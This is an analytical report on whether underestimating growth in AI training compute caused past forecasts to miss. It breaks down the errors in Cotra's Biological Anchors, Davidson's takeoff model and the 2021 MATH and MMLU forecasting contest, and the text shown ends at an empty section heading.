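# Evidence against compute neglect as the main cause of AI forecast misses

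## The compute-neglect explanation and how it can be tested

Compute neglect means forecasting AI capabilities without allowing for growth in training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) and in spending on it. People use it to explain why most forecasts of AI capabilities made since about 2019 proved too slow, including some by good forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites the institute's September 2025 finding that domain experts and superforecasters (people chosen for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments) had both underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. These tests cover competition mathematics, exam knowledge and reading comprehension, respectively.

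Neglect of compute growth is an obvious possible cause of forecast misses. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the compute used for the leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, uses estimates from the research group Epoch AI that put the compute for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) at some 3,000 to 10,000 times that for GPT-2 (2019). Someone who expected the next few models to be only slightly better versions of the last one was leaving out that increase. But other things also improved over the same years, and a forecaster who knows all about compute can still get the date wrong. The question is therefore how much of the miss would have gone away if the forecaster had known the true path of compute.

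### Compute, loss and capability

Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP). A large language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict text. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts at the end of that stage, so lower is better. Perplexity is another way to express the same quantity. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), by the writer Gwern Branwen, gives some reference points. Blind guessing has a loss of 8 bits per character, knowing which letters are common lowers it to about 5, and people reach about 0.7.

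A scaling law is a fitted curve that predicts the loss from the model's size, data or training compute. In its basic form it reads

L(C) = L∞ + a · C^(−α)

where C is compute, L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, a is a constant and α sets how quickly the returns arrive. Kaplan and colleagues fitted power laws of this family to language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). In many such experiments α is small, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), so that huge multiples of compute buy modest reductions in loss. On the curve Branwen used for GPT-3, where α is 0.048 and there is no floor, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about a tenth. A thousand times the compute takes it from 1.73, GPT-3's level, to 1.24.

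However, loss doesn't directly measure capability. Branwen estimates that picking "he" or "she" at random, instead of always getting the pronoun right, would raise a model's loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Any reader would notice the errors, but they would barely change the loss curve. Branwen then asked what abilities the next 30% reduction in loss would bring, and answered "I don't know."

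Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute it takes to reach a fixed level of capability. It improves when methods or data improve. Researchers can measure the improvement, as in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by how much the compute needed for a fixed capability has fallen, or by how much more capability can be reached with a fixed amount of compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given language model performance halved about every eight months, so efficiency grew about 2.8-fold a year.

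Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimated that it grows about tenfold a year. They multiplied the annual growth in compute per dollar (about 1.5 times), hardware investment (about 2.5 times) and algorithmic efficiency (about 3 times) to get 11.25, then rounded down to ten.

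Gains from post-training and inference compute fit this scheme badly, because either can make a model far more useful without changing its pretraining loss. Post-training is the training that follows the text-prediction stage, including reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Inference compute is the computation used to run the model, for example on long reasoning or on many attempts at one problem. Aschenbrenner classified many of these gains as "unhobbling" and counted them separately from effective compute.

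One common measure of AI capability is the time horizon, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes people, that a model can complete at a given success rate. At a 50% success rate, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

### The argument at its strongest

Capability rises with compute when algorithms are held fixed, which gives the compute-neglect explanation some support. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) tested this in two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share algorithms but differ in training compute. The logarithm of time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. With a separate constant for each combination of family and benchmark, a single slope explained about 91% of the remaining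 variation. Whitfill and colleagues did not call this decisive, since it rests on two families and the line flattens somewhat at the top.

Aschenbrenner estimated that training compute had grown at close to five times the speed of Moore's law, the rule of thumb for improving chips, because firms were spending so much more on it. Few people would think to consider that spending, and a forecaster who allowed only for better chips would still have guessed far too low. Better algorithms, the obvious rival explanation, may themselves depend on compute, because researchers need it to test their ideas. If so, a forecaster who neglected compute would miss most of what drives the field.

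The writers who come closest to this position made different claims. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) complained that most AI research had gone on "as if the computation available to the agent were constant". He was writing about how researchers choose their methods, not explaining anyone's forecasts. Branwen, reacting to GPT-3, accused AI researchers of having "no coherent model of how AI progress happens", a criticism that covers much more than compute. *The Scaling Hypothesis* also makes the point about spending, that GPT-3 was expensive for machine learning but cheap by the standards of military or government budgets, so much larger models were affordable.

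Ajeya Cotra, a grantmaker who had built a well-known forecast of her own, comes closest to the compute-neglect explanation. In a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that machine-learning experts and superforecasters both seemed to be "massively underestimating future spending on training runs", and that the scale-up would probably drive another leap in capability. But she was warning about future surprises, and when she discussed the missed forecasts of 2021 and 2022 in the same post, she did not blame them on compute.

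In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner treats algorithms, rather than compute, as the neglected factor. His advice sounds like the compute-neglect thesis: "If you keep being surprised by AI capabilities, just start counting the OOMs." But the OOMs (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) he counted were of effective compute, which includes algorithmic progress. He thought algorithmic progress was about as important as compute and "dramatically underrated", while investment in compute got all the attention.

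### Three mistakes under one name

The phrase "compute neglect" covers three mistakes that need different corrections. A forecaster may extrapolate from benchmark scores, or go by how hard the problem seems, without considering the size of the next training run. Another may consider compute but mispredict its growth, as Cotra thinks the tournament forecasters of 2022 did with future training budgets. A third may predict the growth of compute about right but misjudge how much it will improve AI performance.

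Branwen openly acknowledges having misjudged the returns to scale. Before GPT-3 came out, Branwen expected a model of about 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). It had 175 billion, so the estimate was off by less than a factor of two. Branwen's larger error was to think, despite having read the papers on scaling, that the gains had begun to tail off and that going past 100 billion parameters would therefore be hard to justify.

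Forecasters make a compute error when they ignore compute or misjudge how it will grow, and better information about chips and budgets would correct either mistake. Misjudging what a given amount of compute will achieve is a different kind of error. Someone in 2020 could have known the exact FLOP count of GPT-4 and still had no idea that it would do well on school and college exams. If this also counted as a compute error, almost every underestimate of AI would qualify, and no evidence could count against the compute-neglect explanation.

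### The replacement test

The test replaces the forecaster's compute path with the actual one, keeps every other assumption fixed, and measures how much of the miss remains. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* is a precedent for swapping inputs. It compares Cotra's estimates with those from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 forecasting contest, and runs her model on the contestants' numbers to see how far its output moves.

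The bookkeeping is easiest in factors. Growth in effective compute between the day of the forecast and the target date is

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × run length × algorithmic efficiency

Run length, the time a developer spends on a single training run, drops out where a model ignores it. The blogger Scott Alexander, drawing on an analysis by John Crox, used this split in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) to work out why Cotra's forecast had come out too late. For each factor, divide what happened by what the forecaster expected. Because the factors multiply, the logarithms of the errors add:

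log(total error) = log(spending error) + log(operations-per-dollar error) + log(run-length error) + log(efficiency error)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster looks five years ahead and leaves run length out.

| Growth over five years | Forecast | Actual | Error | Doublings | Share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 10× | 20× | 2× | 1 | 25% |
| Operations per dollar | 4× | 4× | 1× | 0 | 0% |
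| Algorithmic efficiency | 5× | 40× | 8× | 3 | 75% |
| Effective compute | 200× | 3,200× | 16× | 4 | 100% |

With the true compute path, the forecaster's estimate rises from 200 to 400, which is still too low by a factor of eight. Compute therefore explains one of the four doublings she missed, or a quarter of the error on a log scale.

The logarithms matter because, measured in doublings, spending accounts for 25% of the gap whichever error is corrected first. With plain subtraction, its share depends on the order. Correcting spending first raises the forecast by 200, which is 7% of the 3,000-point gap. Correcting efficiency first raises the forecast to 1,600, and the same correction to spending then adds another 1,600, which seems to explain 53% of the gap.

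Forecasts of a date need one more step. If the goal requires a millionfold increase in effective compute and the forecaster thinks each tenfold gain takes three years, she will predict a date eighteen years away. If a tenfold gain really takes one year, the goal is only six years away. The shares are then calculated from the logarithms of the annual growth factors, because she got the growth rates wrong.

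A forecast of a benchmark score or a time horizon also includes a term for the performance that a given amount of effective compute delivers. Errors in this term include misjudged returns to effective compute and unforeseen gains from inference compute and new post-training methods, although the operations a developer uses for post-training still count as training compute.

In this report, the "main cause" of a miss is one that accounts for more than half of the total error, measured in logarithms. In the invented case, the compute forecast would have had to be off by more than a factor of four to be the main cause. Errors can also point in opposite directions. If a forecaster expected too much spending and too little algorithmic progress, compute's share of her error is negative, and correcting her compute forecast makes her overall forecast worse.

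### Where the test is open to dispute

"Leave every other assumption alone" is the contestable instruction, because compute may drive algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues modelled the link with a standard equation from the economics of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the compute that researchers spend on experiments, λ is the return to experimenting, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. A forecaster who underestimates compute should therefore also underestimate algorithmic progress, and the test as stated counts that second error as an error about algorithms even though it follows from the first.

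Whitfill and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5 times a year. If compute grows about fourfold a year, λ/β is roughly 0.9. In the invented example, a twofold compute error would then cause 0.9 doublings of efficiency error, and compute's share would rise from 25% to nearly 48%, which is still slightly too small to make it a main cause.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also supports this worry. By its extrapolation, two innovations could account for most of the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2023: the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a later rebalancing of model size against data. The benefit of both depends on scale, so some of the progress that seems to come from many new ideas may come from a few ideas that helped more as models grew.

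There are two replies. First, Whitfill and colleagues assumed that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, partly to keep the model simple. When they add human researchers in an appendix, compute contributes less. Second, the test concerns what a particular forecaster would have concluded, and one who took her efficiency figure from a published estimate would have kept it whatever she learned about budgets. The strict version is therefore the better default, and the looser one can serve as a generous reading when a result is close.

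Another difficulty is that the "actual" compute path is often an estimate. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found no training-compute figure for 19 of the 27 closed systems in his audit, including every 2026 closed release he selected. Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a 50% time horizon from METR.

### What counterevidence can prove

The compute-neglect explanation is hardest to test for forecasters who never considered compute, because they left no assumed compute path to replace. The evidence about them has to be indirect, and it is easy to overinterpret.

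Cotra modelled compute explicitly in 2020 and still predicted slower progress than occurred, so awareness of compute was not enough to prevent a miss. But her miss does not prove that forecasters who ignored compute were wrong for the same reason. A superforecaster who never looked at data on training runs may have been wrong because of that omission, and accurate data might have corrected the forecast.

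Forecasts in which the same people predicted both compute and capability come closer to testing the explanation. If those who expected more compute did not expect more capability, then their capability forecasts did not depend on their compute forecasts, and correcting the compute forecasts would probably not have changed the capability forecasts. A defender can reply that this is still a kind of neglect, because the forecasters had a compute estimate and did not use it, but in that case they lacked a view of how compute affects capability.

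Estimates of how much AI progress came from algorithms are weaker evidence than they look, because a forecaster can foresee a large factor and overlook a small one. Working out how much each factor contributed to her error also requires knowing what she assumed about it.

Timing can rule out some spending on compute as an explanation for a forecast miss. Money that firms committed after a surprising result cannot have produced that result, so failing to foresee the money does not explain why forecasters missed the result. The compute used for the surprising model could still explain the miss. Whether a forecaster should have anticipated that compute depends on how it compared with the compute used for models she already knew.

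## Biological Anchors and Takeoff Speeds, forecasts built on compute

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines, usually called Biological Anchors, is a good case for the replacement test because she wrote down the compute path she expected. It estimates when a developer will be able to afford enough compute to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra's median was about 2050. In 2023 her colleague Tom Davidson extended the approach in his Takeoff Speeds model, which predicted full automation of the economy around 2040.

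Both dates now look late. Scott Alexander's 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten puts the current range of opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Neither event has happened, so nobody can score the dates yet. The "miss" here is the gap between the old forecast and the same kind of model's output with newer numbers. The inputs are easier to check, because researchers have since measured most of them.

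### From a brain to a date

Cotra's model estimates how much training compute transformative AI would need with 2020 algorithms and how much a developer could afford in each later year.

For the first half, Cotra treated the human brain as proof that some finite amount of computation is enough for general intelligence. Her central guess was that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and that a neural network built with 2020 methods would need ten times as much to match it. Existing networks have a typical ratio of computation to parameters, which gave her a model with about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. She then turned to scaling laws, including those of Kaplan and colleagues, to estimate the training data. She assumed that the data needed grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, which comes to roughly 10¹³ data points for a model of this size. Multiplying gives

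training compute ≈ 10¹⁶ FLOP per second × 10¹³ data points × H seconds = H × 10²⁹ FLOP

H is the effective horizon length, roughly how long the model has to act before it learns whether it did well. For predicting the next word, H is about a second. For running a scientific project it could be years. (Cotra used probability distributions, which centre about ten times higher, at H × 10³⁰.) She didn't know which horizon was right, so she spread her probability across three ranges of H and added three anchors that count the brain's "training" in other ways.

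| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like computation, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
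| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. These medians come from a 2022 Epoch AI summary, which reverses the weights on the short and long horizons.

The second half of the model projects three trends. Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025, then doubles about every two years until it approaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The price of compute halves every 2.5 years. Every two to three years, better algorithms halve the compute needed, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

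Cotra thought, for example, that a developer might spend $100 billion on a training run in 2040. She assumed a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. If the price halves eight times by 2040, a dollar buys about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and $100 billion buys 2.6 × 10³⁰. If algorithms also halve the requirement eight times, that compute is equivalent to about 6.6 × 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is enough for the median of the short-horizon anchor but not for that of the medium-horizon anchor. The model repeats this calculation for every year and adds up the probability of all the requirements the developer could meet. It gives about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. When she posted the report, in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that the particular estimates were "very much in flux".

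### Cotra's own correction in 2022

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median ten years earlier, to 2040. If her error had been underestimating compute, most of that shift should have come from changes in her estimates of chips and budgets. But she listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the one about chips came last.

The correction was still large, because she had underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten. Her reference chip was about to be replaced by one that offered about 2.5 times as much compute per dollar, large companies paid about 2.5 times less than the rental price she had used, and developers had learned to keep their chips busier, which added another factor of 1.5. But the correction raised only her starting point, not her growth rate. Under her long-run inputs, effective compute grows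 about 2.5-fold a year, so starting ten times higher is equivalent to about two and a half years of growth.

The first item on the list was a lower bar for transformative AI. In 2020 Cotra pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of AI research and engineering would be enough, since that would soon lead to the other capabilities. She also came to think that such a model might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made the short horizons more plausible and the required compute smaller. Both changes concern how much compute transformative AI requires. Further down the list, she added that investment in research would probably rise as AI made money, so hardware and algorithms would improve faster than the fixed trends in her forecast.

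She became slightly more cautious about spending. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes her as saying, after technology shares fell that year, that a billion-dollar run by 2025 seemed "a little less likely" than when she wrote the report.

### The billion-dollar training run

The original forecast of $1 billion by 2025 was bold. The most expensive published training run she knew of, for DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaStar, had cost about $1 million, so the budget would have to double every six months for five years. She thought it quite likely that somebody would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021.

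Spending grew more slowly than Cotra forecast. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Epoch's estimate for the most expensive training run as of 2023 was less than a tenth of her $1 billion, though already above the $35 million that the median superforecaster expected for 2024. Running the superforecasters' inputs through Cotra's model moves its median date for transformative AI to about 2090. Epoch later estimated that OpenAI spent about $400 million training GPT-4.5, which came out in early 2025. By that estimate, Cotra's forecast was too high by a factor of 2.5, or about eight months of growth at the pace she assumed.

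Her pessimism about chip prices pushed her estimate the other way. On her 2020 numbers, $1 billion would have bought about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, and Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5 used more than 10²⁶. Cotra's 2020 forecast for the size of the largest training run in 2025 was therefore about right.

### Splitting the error

For his comparison of growth rates, Alexander used figures that John Crox had assembled from Epoch's data for a 2025 re-run of Davidson's model. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it really grew 10.7-fold. They expected algorithmic efficiency to grow 1.3-fold a year, and it grew 3-fold. Dividing one by the other leaves training compute, which they expected to grow 2.8-fold and which grew 3.6-fold. (That the review has 3.6 for two different quantities is confusing, but they are separate.)

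The total error is a factor of 3.0 a year, or 1.6 doublings. Algorithms account for 1.2 of those doublings (about 77%) and compute for the remaining 0.4 (about 23%). If the forecasters had known the true growth of compute and changed nothing else, they would have expected effective compute to grow 4.6-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. If they had known only the true rate of algorithmic progress instead, they would have expected 8.3-fold growth.

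Alexander finds both forecasters "pretty close" on spending and on the price of compute, so even the 23% is not mainly a failure to predict spending. Some of the gap arose because they left out the length of training runs, which developers have been extending.

Cotra did not forecast a steady growth rate. Up to 2025, she expected spending to grow fourfold a year and compute per dollar 1.3-fold, so training compute would grow 5.3-fold a year, faster than the 3.6-fold Alexander reports. Compute's share of her error is negative for these five years, meaning that using the true figure for training compute would have made her forecast of effective compute worse.

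She expected the boom in spending to cool after 2025. With budgets doubling every two years, training compute grows only 1.9-fold a year. If it keeps growing 3.6-fold a year instead, compute will account for 44% of her error in those years and algorithms for 56%. A defender of the compute explanation should put most weight on this period, since most of the wait until 2050 falls in it. But this split holds only if companies keep up that pace, and Crox himself doubted they could sustain it much beyond 2030.

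### Davidson's model and Crox's re-run

Cotra assumed that hardware and algorithms improve at fixed rates. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson used standard growth models from economics to make both rates depend on how much the world spends on research. In his model, as AI improves, it attracts investment and takes over some research tasks. This speeds up progress in hardware and software, which leads to better AI.

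Davidson still measured progress in effective compute. He assumed that full automation would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and that AI able to automate a fifth of all tasks would need 10,000 times less. According to Alexander, the feedback from AI to research moved the median for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043. Crox starts from a slightly different milestone, full economic automation, which the original model put at around 2040.

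Crox found a much bigger error in growth than Alexander did. By his count, the original model had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year, against an actual 12-fold. According to his notes, the lower figure comes from settings in which the share of world output spent on computer chips grows 19% a year, the share of those chips used for AI training grows about 55%, and the world economy grows 3%. Together these make training compute grow 1.9-fold a year, and software improvements of roughly 30% a year bring the growth in effective compute to about 2.5-fold. For the actual figure, Crox used Epoch's estimates of four- to fivefold growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency.

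A total of 12 implies the lower end of the range for compute. On that figure, Davidson was off by a factor of 2.1 a year on compute and 2.3 on algorithms, so compute accounts for 47% of the miss and algorithms for 53%.

| Forecast | Compute, forecast and actual | Algorithms, forecast and actual | Compute's share of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra and Davidson, Alexander's rates | 2.8× and 3.6× | 1.3× and 3.0× | 23% |
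| Cotra's inputs, 2020 to 2025 | 5.3× and 3.6× | 1.3× and 3.0× | Negative |
| Cotra's inputs after 2025, if growth continues | 1.9× and 3.6× | 1.3× and 3.0× | 44% |
| Davidson's settings, Crox's totals | 1.9× and 4× | 1.3× and 3.0× | 47% |

The error about algorithms is the same size in every row. Compute's share changes mainly because the forecasts of compute differ so much, and partly because Crox's figure for actual growth is a little higher than Alexander's. The last row is too close to call. Epoch's headline estimate was that compute grew 4.6-fold a year, and using that number raises compute's share to 51%, which would narrowly make it the main cause.

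Because the result is this close, it is fair to test the more generous assumption that more compute also speeds up algorithmic progress. If every doubling of compute brings 0.9 doublings of efficiency, compute's share of Davidson's growth error rises to about 90%, but on Alexander's rates it reaches only 44%. The assumption is partly justified for Davidson because in his model software improves as firms put more researchers and computing power into research. Crox got software to improve threefold a year by raising the growth of those inputs from 18% a year to 140%.

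However, the model has separate settings for research inputs and training runs. If Davidson had entered the true path of training compute, the model would still have had software improving by about 30% a year, at least until AI began to do much of the research. He would also have needed information about research effort, some of which comes from people. So I read the 90% as an upper limit on what Davidson would have got right by following training runs more closely.

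Spending also explains less of Davidson's miss than the 47% suggests. His settings assume that training spending grows 1.9-fold a year, but it grew about 2.5-fold a year according to Epoch's data. This gap accounts for roughly a sixth of the total error. The rest of the compute error comes from chips, which improve very slowly in the original settings, according to Crox. Their actual performance per dollar rose by roughly 35% to 60% a year.

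### How far each correction moves the date

Besides changing the growth rates in his re-run, Crox lowered the effective compute required for full automation from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³². He assumed that the best systems of late 2024 embodied about 10²⁷ effective FLOP and could automate perhaps 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson's model has a gap of six orders of magnitude in effective compute between automating 1% of tasks and automating all of them, so full automation would require a little over five orders of magnitude more than those systems had.

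| Correction to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox then allowed for a slowdown as training runs became harder to pay for, and ended with an average estimate of 2030.

Correcting the requirement moves the date more than correcting growth does. It moves the date about eight years earlier if done first and six if done second, while correcting growth moves it about five years earlier if done first and three if done second. Growth therefore accounts for between a quarter and a half of the eleven years, and only about half of the growth error is about compute. On the strict reading, a correct forecast of training compute would have closed perhaps an eighth to a quarter of the gap.

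Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox puts in Epoch's numbers, and he argues that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast "very close". But Epoch's numbers on compute and algorithms together moved the model's forecast only to late 2034. The rest of the shift to 2030 came from Crox's judgement of how much research AI could already do, which he put at anywhere from 1% to 10% and called the more debatable of his two changes. Nobody had measured that share the way Epoch measured spending or chip prices.

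### Why the estimate for algorithms was so low

Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from one study, Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They retrained six open-source models that had each led the field in image classification at some point between 2012 and 2019. They trained each one until it performed as well as AlexNet, the winning model of 2012, and recorded how much compute that took. The 2019 model, EfficientNet-B0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the requirement halved about every 16 months.

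That is a growth rate of about 1.7-fold a year, which Cotra lowered to about 1.3-fold. In a passage that Alexander reprints, she explained that she thought progress on image classification would overstate progress towards transformative AI. Researchers could aim directly at a simple benchmark with a clear score, but they could not yet aim at a transformative model, so any improvement would have to come through work on other tasks. Such a model might also need advances in several areas at once, such as vision, language and motor control.

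The argument is reasonable, but the opposite turned out to be true. Alexander's explanation is that researchers had already found most of the savings on the easy task of matching AlexNet, while plenty remained to be found at the frontier. Later estimates of algorithmic efficiency for language models are much higher than Hernandez and Brown's figure for images.

Cotra's downward adjustment contributed less to the error on algorithms than her choice of evidence did. On a log scale, about 30% of that error came from lowering the published figure of 1.7 to 1.3, and 70% from the gap between 1.7 and the 3.0 that Epoch later found. If Cotra had raised the figure by the same proportion instead, she would have had about 2.2, still well short of 3.0. Even so, this small judgement call reduced the accuracy of Alexander's forecast of effective compute about as much as the entire error on training compute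 did. Leaving the published figure alone would have raised his forecast from 3.6-fold to about 4.7-fold, while perfect knowledge of the growth of training compute would have raised it to 4.6-fold.

Cotra said that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on the other three main parts of the model, and she expected many readers to want a different number. Besides Hernandez and Brown's work, the only systematic study she knew of was Katja Grace's from 2013, which mostly predated deep learning and found halving times ranging from 13 to 36 months. But Hernandez and Brown had already reported faster progress for some language and game-playing systems, as a reader pointed out in the comments on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. Another commenter there had heard that newer data showed efficiency doubling every year, and asked whether Cotra was still assuming 2.5 years.

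The model's structure made the problem harder to notice, because Cotra gave the required compute a very wide probability distribution but entered the rate of algorithmic progress for each anchor as a single number. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher who reviewed the report in 2022, objected to this and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. According to Alexander, the model gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as today's median forecast. That chance would have been higher if the model had allowed for the possibility that its estimate of 30% algorithmic progress a year was badly wrong.

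### Whether the compute requirement was the bigger mistake

Some critics think the real error was trying to derive a compute requirement from biology, and that the attention to growth rates misses this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, made the case in 2021. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Cotra and Davidson worked, quotes much of it. Yudkowsky argued that whoever built human-level AI would use a method Cotra could not describe, and that her numbers for parameters and training data would be "wildly inapplicable" to it. Engineers with a better idea might need vastly less compute than evolution needed to produce the brain.

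Karnofsky replied that the report gives something closer to a soft upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive. If today's methods would work given enough compute, then transformative AI is likely by the time somebody can afford that compute, and a method that needs less compute would only bring the date forward. I find this a more convincing defence of the framework than of the forecast. In the report, Cotra weighed the same argument against reasons for delay and decided to treat her result as "a rough central estimate", so it counts as a miss if it comes out decades late.

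Yudkowsky suspected that GPT-style models would stop improving not far above the level of GPT-3, and he was wrong. Alexander points out that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected hasn't arrived either, and that the scaling laws have mostly held. But Yudkowsky was closer than Cotra on when AI would arrive. He had reasoned that if current methods were going to take until the 2050s, people would find something faster, so one way or another AI would come sooner than Cotra thought.

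Alexander accepts that the anchors were shaky. He thinks horizons of seconds and of years are both wrong, and that something between hours and months is more likely. But he thinks this hardly matters, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the forecast. The forecast also spans about twelve orders of magnitude, so it depends much more on the growth rate than on the exact endpoint.

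He is right about Cotra's model, where the growth rate was the bigger problem. At the 2.5-fold annual growth of Cotra's long-run inputs, twelve orders of magnitude take 30 years. At 10.7-fold, they take less than 12. Moving from the medium-horizon anchor to the short one removes about 2.5 orders of magnitude, which shortens the forecast by six years at the slower rate and a little over two at the faster one. Six years is still a meaningful difference, and in Davidson's model, where Crox cut the compute requirement by nearly four orders of magnitude, the requirement mattered more than the growth rate.

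One critic of Alexander's review was not reassured by the idea that the anchors' errors cancel out. Averaging helps when several sound methods each carry random error. The evolution anchor adds up the computation of every nervous system in history, most of it in nematode worms, and the critic took this as a sign that the process generating the anchors was no longer tied to reality. If so, the average came out sensible by luck. Alexander partly concedes this, saying that it is still hard to tell.

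The same critic argued that reasoning models had changed the relationship between training compute and capability. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about a hundred times the training compute of the one before. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4, yet progress sped up. Alexander thinks the gain from letting models reason for longer is too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. Neither a change in that relationship nor an inflated compute requirement would be an error about compute growth. If the critics are right about the anchors, compute growth explains less of Cotra's miss than the growth rates alone suggest.

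Yudkowsky noticed that the report put transformative AI 30 years away, where people always put it, according to an old joke among forecasters. He suspected that a model with so many adjustable inputs would produce whatever date its author was comfortable with. If so, a better figure for algorithms in 2020 might have led Cotra to choose a higher requirement, leaving the date near 2050. The replacement test can't detect this because it holds every other assumption fixed.

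Karnofsky answered that past forecasts don't cluster around 30 years as neatly as the joke suggests, and that people who used the report reached medians ranging from 15 to 40 years. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra wrote that large revisions would make her earlier work look less reasonable, which gave her a reason to update too slowly, and that most of her friends expected AI soon, which pulled her the other way. None of this shows that she tuned the result. On algorithms, at least, she had one recent study to work from and openly explained how she had used it.

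## The 2021 forecasts of the MATH and MMLU benchmarks

Cotra and Davidson forecast compute and worked out a date from it. Most forecasters predict a capability directly, as did the participants in a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned in August 2021. Some of their forecasts were far off. They expected the best score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, to be 12.7% in June 2022, but it was 50.3%.

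### The contest and its first year

Steinhardt had helped create two of the four benchmarks in the contest, MATH and MMLU. MATH has 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, and a program marks each final answer right or wrong. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, some at the level of professional exams, and random guessing scores about 25%. The other two benchmarks test computer vision. For each of the four benchmarks, forecasters gave a probability distribution for the best published score on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

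| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solve competition problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognise actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | Classify images that an adversary has altered | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. According to Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters thought it extremely unlikely that any model would score above 20% on MATH. They weren't too cautious about everything, though, since they overestimated how well models would do on altered images.

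The contest itself had problems. The forecasting company Hypermind recruited 60 to 70 people, and the prizes came to about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, later gave a 40% chance that wider limits would have brought the MMLU result inside his interval. He thought the MATH result would very likely still have fallen outside his interval for that benchmark.

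Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record. Samotsvety could make its distribution as wide as it liked, and 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for MATH scores in 2026. So better pay and a better website would probably not have prevented the miss on MATH.

Google published Minerva's 50.3% result on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. If Google had published it a day later, the published record would still have been 6.9%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The whole miss therefore comes from this one model, and the way Google built it shows how much of the miss was due to compute.

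### What scale alone would have predicted

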